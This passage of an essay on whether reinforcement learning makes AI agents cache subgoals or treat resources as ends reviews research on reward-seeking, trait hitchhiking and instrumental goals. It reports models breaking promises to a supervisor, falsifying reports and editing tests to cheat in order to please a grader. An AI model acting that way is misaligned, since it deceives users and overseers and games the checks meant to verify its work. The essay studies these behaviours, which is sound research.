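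The training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) would raise the score fastest, then changes the weights slightly in that direction. It does not calculate the payoff formula, or record how often a subgoal recurs or how much planning a stored value would avoid. Trained agents will therefore cache in the right places only if something in training has roughly the same effect as each term in the formula.

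### What could stand in for each term

The saving s affects training only if planning lowers the score. Some developers subtract a penalty for long reasoning. If the penalty is 0.01 units per token and an agent writes 200 tokens on each job to work out what charge is worth, it loses 2 units per job. Training will then favor versions of the agent that skip this reasoning and still choose well. Without a penalty, the extra tokens don't lower the score, however much they cost to generate.

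Limited capacity can have a similar effect. If the agent can write at most 4,000 tokens per job, thinking about charge leaves fewer tokens for everything else. A language model also does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't do a long search when it makes a choice without writing any reasoning.

Weights shared across training tasks can play the role of recurrence, n. If charge is useful in 60 of 100 training tasks, all 60 can push the same weights in the same direction, while a trick that helps in only one task is reinforced by that task alone. This works only if the network represents charge as the same thing in all 60 tasks. If it learns 60 unrelated habits, each is reinforced only by its own task. The count also measures how often charge is useful during training, which may differ from how often it is useful afterward.

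When training puts a preference in the network's weights, the checking cost m and the set-up cost K almost disappear. The preference affects behavior without a separate lookup, and the developer has already paid for the training run, so K is mainly whatever else the network could have learned with the same capacity. Caching is therefore more attractive here than for a robot that writes and reads notes.

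Training represents the staleness loss pL worst of all the terms, because it responds only to losses that occur during training and are counted by the grader. Suppose the robot trains in houses where its preference for charge misleads it in 1% of uses and loses 10 units each time. With s at 2 and m at zero, each use gains 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 units on average, so training strengthens the preference. The robot then moves to a house where the preference misleads it in 25% of uses. Each use now loses 0.5 units on average, but training has ended, so nothing weakens the preference.

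Training can also miss rare losses, such as the robot running out of battery on the cellar stairs. A loss that happens once in a million tasks has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 training tasks.

### A simple default beside a flexible policy

Limited capacity might be enough to produce something like habit. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent with two neural networks of the same size that receive the same observations. One network holds a flexible policy, π, which chooses the agent's actions. The other holds a default policy, π₀, which the flexible policy can follow or override. Training maximizes

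expected reward − β × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where L stands for description length, the amount of information needed to write something down. L(π₀) measures how complicated the default is, L(π | π₀) measures how far the flexible policy departs from it, and β sets the weight of both penalties. To keep the default simple, the researchers added noise to its connections and made training favor more noise, since noisy connections carry less information.

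The departure penalty shifts the default toward choices the agent makes often. If the default gives an action probability q, an agent that is certain to take that action adds −ln q to the penalty. When the only choices are to dock or keep working, a default that gives each a probability of 0.5 leads to a penalty of 0.69 every time. If the default instead gives docking a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when the agent docks and 2.30 when it keeps working. This biased default has the lower average penalty only if docking is right more than 73% of the time.

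The complexity penalty then limits how much the default can take into account. "Go to the dock" is simpler than "go to the dock if at least three rooms are left", so the longer rule belongs in the default only if it prevents enough departures to make up for its length.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent had to go to, and it indicated one place more often than the other. The agent's default policy learned to ignore the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the flexible policy, the agent went to the more frequent place even when the cue indicated the other.

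They also simulated an agent that first earned reward by taking an action and later received reward whether it acted or not. It kept acting for longer under the second arrangement if it had trained for longer under the first. Disabling the default weakened this effect, much as suppressing a brain region restored flexibility in heavily trained mice.

In the simulations, after training on several related tasks, an agent with the penalties also learned a new task of the same kind faster than an agent without them. This suggests a benefit that the payoff formula leaves out, since a simple default can be useful even if it saves no planning on the tasks the agent already knows.

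That distinction matters here because the default in these simulations doesn't save any computing, since both networks run at every step. The penalties reduce the amount of information in the agent's behavior, which resembles s only if complicated behavior also takes longer to compute. The default also stores actions, so it is closer to a cached plan than to a cached value. And the researchers supplied the two policies and both penalties. Developers of language models often penalize departures from an earlier version of the model, but that version is as complicated as the new one, so the penalty preserves old behavior without simplifying it.

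### Reasoning effort without a penalty

Some language models adjust how they reason even when there is no penalty for using tokens. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a list of on-off variables and a set of trials showing the variables and an output. Two of the variables determined the output through a logical rule, such as "both must be on". The models were given the rule and had to find the pair.

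One strategy is to check each pair in turn against all the trials. The other is to list every possible pair and cross some off after each trial. Checking pairs in turn is easy to keep track of, but the number of pairs rises from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen. Elimination requires keeping a long list, which is worthwhile when each trial removes many pairs.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 problems and tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. For each, they also tested a related model without the same reasoning training. With three variables, the models mostly checked pairs. With more variables, they increasingly used elimination. They switched to elimination less when the rule was "exactly one must be on" or its opposite, where each trial narrows the list less, and the Qwen models hardly switched at all. Answers grew longer with more variables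 and trials, and were longest for these two harder rules.

The paper's conclusion that models can learn to use computation economically without a reward for doing so is stronger than its results justify. A model rewarded only for correct answers would also write more on harder problems, because the extra writing helps it get them right. To show economy, a model would have to stop reasoning when more reasoning would still help slightly, but not enough to be worth the tokens. The number of pairs and trials also accounted for only a modest part of the variation in strategy, with a fit of 0.16, where 1 is perfect.

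The models also couldn't cache anything, because each problem was separate. The experiment shows that trained models can choose a method to suit a task's structure, which an agent would need to do to plan in some cases and rely on a stored value in others. It doesn't show that training made them do this to save effort.

### Why varied training might favor general patterns

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, treats recurrence more directly. It uses a toy model to study when training produces reward-seeking, which it describes as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on that reasoning. The alternative is a local skill, a way to do well in one environment without thinking about reward.

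For each training environment, the model tracks

- how often the agent uses reward-seeking reasoning
- how well it scores when it does, and when it doesn't
- how quickly each of the two skills improves with practice
- how much the reasoning and each skill transfer to other environments.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over the local skill in two ways. It may score higher from the start and spread before the local skill catches up, or it may start level and improve faster. If the local skill catches up too soon, the agent reaches a perfect score without reward-seeking, and training no longer strengthens reward-seeking.

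A simplified calculation shows why the number of environments matters. Let f be the share of attempts that use a general pattern, and g the extra reward it earns. The network controls f through its log-odds, x, so that f = 1/(1 + e^−x). The gradient of expected reward with respect to x is then

f(1 − f)g

This is tiny when f is tiny, because the agent rarely tries the pattern and so rarely experiences its benefit. With a step size of 1, a pattern that starts at share f₀ takes about 1/(f₀g) steps to become common, which is 500 steps for f₀ = 0.01 and g = 0.2.

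Suppose local skills catch up after 100 steps and don't transfer, while progress with the general pattern in one environment gives a fifth as much progress in every other. Training in N environments then pushes toward the pattern 1 + 0.2(N − 1) times as strongly as training in one. For the pattern to take hold before local skills catch up, the push has to be five times as strong, which takes 21 environments. If the pattern starts at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the push has to be 50 times as strong, which takes 246 environments.

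The blog post's simulations show the same relationship. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and the boundary is almost a straight line on a log-log plot. The relationship also held when the environments differed, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

The conclusion depends heavily on those conditions. If general reasoning has no advantage in score or speed of learning, adding environments may not favor it. The post also lists several unrealistic assumptions, such as that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve the agent's performance when it does think about reward, and that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between.

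Its author notes in a footnote that the same model could describe other patterns that help in enough of training, such as instrumental power-seeking. A cached liking for resources would be another, since "get more charge" might transfer from vacuuming to laundry more easily than a trick for getting around a particular sofa. Researchers would have to measure whether it does.

A commenter on the post objected that the model has no term for how much learning each pattern requires. If one general pattern can replace many local skills, an agent with limited capacity should end up with the general pattern, however rare it was at first, because it needs to learn less. But if reward-seeking works only when the agent already has the local skill, learning to seek reward as well is a waste. This objection concerns K in the payoff formula. Its second half applies to a cached liking for charge, since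 the robot still has to know how to vacuum.

The post does note that reward-seeking may not be favored if long reasoning is penalized. The same penalties should favor a cached value, because an agent with a stored liking for charge avoids the tokens it would use to think about the grader on every job. A length penalty could therefore suppress reward-seeking and encourage caching, so we can't assume that the results of an experiment on reward-seeking also hold for cached subgoals.

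### Traits that spread without being useful

To test such models, researchers need to measure how training changes a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports that the framework worked across several training pipelines and models. It is meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that are still mostly qualitative.

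Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a similar account from the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes under natural selection. Let z be the amount of the trait in a response, and let w be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait is

Cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz]

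where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait become more likely. The other term covers changes in how much of the trait a given response has. It is zero for anything that an observer can read off the response itself, because the same words show the same trait before and after the update.

Suppose half of the robot's attempts include hoarding charge, and an update makes those attempts 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so hoarding rises from 50% of attempts to 55%. This calculation is the same whether hoarding earned the extra reward or careful planning earned it and hoarding tended to occur in the same attempts. Soubki and colleagues call hoarding a hitchhiker in the second case.

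The first test of this used a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward did not depend on the trait, but the trait rose when it was correlated with good actions and fell when it was correlated with bad ones. A trait that none of the actions had at the start could not rise.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the training run. They rewarded only correct answers. To measure deference to the user, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and counted how often its answer followed the suggestion. The Price equation closely matched how this measure changed over 100 updates.

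The close match is more informative about the measurement than about the cause. The equation holds for any change in probabilities, and calculating w requires the model from both before and after the update, so the equation alone can't predict where training will lead.

But hitchhiking makes evidence about caching harder to interpret. A trained agent's general liking for resources doesn't show that caching the liking was worthwhile, even during training, because the liking may have spread only because it happened to accompany something useful. To show that caching was worthwhile, a researcher would have to show that the liking grows with s or n and shrinks with pL.

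### Reward-seeking in trained models

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a general disposition comes from research on reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

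A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers usually behave alike, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, the style each used showed whether the grader's or the users' preference had more influence.

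The researchers chose styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. In all three comparisons, the later versions of o3 chose the grader's style more often than the earliest version did. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less over training. The trend was clear on some tests but weak or mixed on others.

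Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
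|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model showed the same pattern in a second test, which put it under pressure to falsify reports. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, also describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

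Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favor of the grader on one feature of coding style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

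The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so the researchers warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work on it.

In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 for a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* Olmo 3 suits this test because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Vigji also used invented documents with opposing preferences, but the effect did not replicate.

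The two studies are compatible if reward-seeking depends on how a developer trains a model. The toy model would predict this, since training runs differ in how varied they are and in how common reward-seeking is at the start. But the studies' results could also differ because of their methods, and one positive training run and one failed replication are not enough to show that reinforcement learning generally has this effect.

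Even a solid result about reward-seeking would be only indirect evidence about caching. A model that works out what its grader will reward on each task is planning afresh to get that reward, and hasn't necessarily stored a value for any subgoal.

The honesty experiment resembles the outcome-devaluation test, and the late version of o3 behaved like a planner. Its honesty largely disappeared when it no longer earned the grader's approval. If the model had cached a high value for keeping promises, it should have kept them anyway. The comparison isn't exact, because the new information came through further training, which could also have altered a cached value. But the result doesn't support the idea that more reinforcement learning turned honesty from a means of earning approval into a fixed habit.

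### Whether a means becomes an end

A cached value for resources would be more worrying if training made resources an end in themselves, because refreshing the value would not then stop the agent from wanting them. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued in 2022 that this could happen. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them, until the agent pursued resources even where they served no further purpose. They compared this with the way humans evolved to want things that had helped their ancestors reproduce, such as prestige.

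The argument is plausible because training rewards agents for their behavior, and an agent that wants charge for its own sake can behave exactly like one that wants charge in order to finish the job. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) draws on the toy model to make a related distinction between training that changes a model's actions and training that changes its motivations. In that framework, rewarding a behavior also strengthens the motivation behind it. If a few of the robot's successful trips to the dock came from a liking for charge itself, rewarding those trips would strengthen that liking.

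One reply is that training also includes tasks where more resources don't help. A robot that wants charge as an end wastes 10 units whenever it docks with one light job left, so training should favor a robot that docks only when docking is useful. The objection that planning is easy strengthens this reply, because an agent that easily sees why it needs charge gains little from also wanting it as an end.

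The reply applies only to losses that occur during training. If the robot always has plenty of work during training, wanting charge as an end never lowers its score, so training doesn't favor either motivation. A developer could add tasks where charge is useless, but this would remove that desire only in situations the network treats as similar to those tasks.

In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reason to expect subgoals to stay tied to their purpose. They argued that a subgoal comes with implicit limits, because an agent pursuing it also needs other things for the same end. For example, a robot that wants charge so it can clean the house won't knock over a bookcase to reach the dock sooner, since that would make the house harder to clean. It would not have this reason to be careful if it wanted charge for its own sake.

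This describes an agent that plans, or at least compares a cached value with everything else at stake, well. It is less reassuring about an agent that has cached only that more is better. That agent has stored the subgoal without the reasons that limited it, and it will respect the limits only if it also stored those limits or works them out again.

If an agent never refreshes a cached value, that value can last as long as an end. This may be common in AI agents, because the weights of most models stay fixed after training. The agent can then correct a value stored in its weights only by reasoning about the case and acting on its conclusion. If it does, the cached value loses its influence, much as Moskovitz and colleagues' flexible policy overrides the default policy.

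Ngo and colleagues show that training could produce ends of this kind, but the replies to their argument show that it doesn't have to. Højmark and colleagues' measurements can't settle whether it does, because their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for itself and models that seek it for some other purpose.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would vary the terms of the payoff formula during training and then check whether agents cache where the formula predicts. Brown and Young (2026) ran an experiment on this scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, comparing more than 100 sequences of training tasks and testing the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

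The subgoal could be access to a test server for a coding agent. Asking for access takes effort worth 10 units, and in most tasks the server helps enough to justify this. The agent can work out whether it will help by reading through the project's settings. Researchers would train copies of the same model in eight conditions, varying three things separately:

- **Recurrence.** The server is available in 20 training tasks or in 200. Other tasks without a server make up the difference, so that all the agents get the same amount of training.
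- **Planning cost.** Working out whether the server helps takes about 50 tokens or about 200, with a penalty of 0.01 units per token. The saving s is therefore 0.5 or 2.
- **Rate of change.** The settings make the server useless in 1% or in 10% of the tasks that offer it. An agent that asks anyway loses 10 units, so pL is 0.1 or 1.

If m is zero and K is 15 units, as it was for the battery note, the formula gives these payoffs from caching:

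| Saving (s) | Staleness loss (pL) | Payoff with 20 uses | Payoff with 200 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 23 | 365 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 185 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −7 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −25 | −115 |

After training, the researchers would change the settings so that the server is useless in every task, and give the agents no further feedback. They would also ask each agent separately whether the server affects the result, to check that it has understood the change. They would measure caching by how often agents still ask for access when they have the information to see that the server is useless.

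The researchers could then test whether the same agents had come to treat access to the server as an end. In some tasks, they would instruct the agents to work out what the server contributes before deciding whether to request access. If the requests stop, the agents had relied on a cached value or a cached plan. If the agents keep requesting access even after correctly concluding that the server contributes nothing, access has become something like an end. Raising the effort needed to get access would help identify a cached plan, since an agent that compares values should ask less often as the effort rises.

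The experiment also needs a control for hitchhiking. Before the main training, the researchers could teach the model to write a log entry in many of its better attempts, even though the entry never affects the score. If agents go on writing log entries as persistently as they ask for the server, the server's usefulness probably doesn't explain why they keep asking for it. Brown and Young found that salient features strongly influenced their agents, so the server should be equally conspicuous in every condition.

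The bottom row of the table, where each use of a cached value loses 0.5 units, provides the most informative comparison. If repetition alone creates habits, agents that had the server in 200 tasks should ask for it more persistently than agents that had it in 20, in every row. If training approximates the payoff formula, the bottom row should show no such increase, because ten times as many uses also give training ten times as many chances to weaken the habit. Rerunning the experiment without the token penalty would test the role of s. If the agents cached just as much without the penalty, saved computation could not be the reason they cache.
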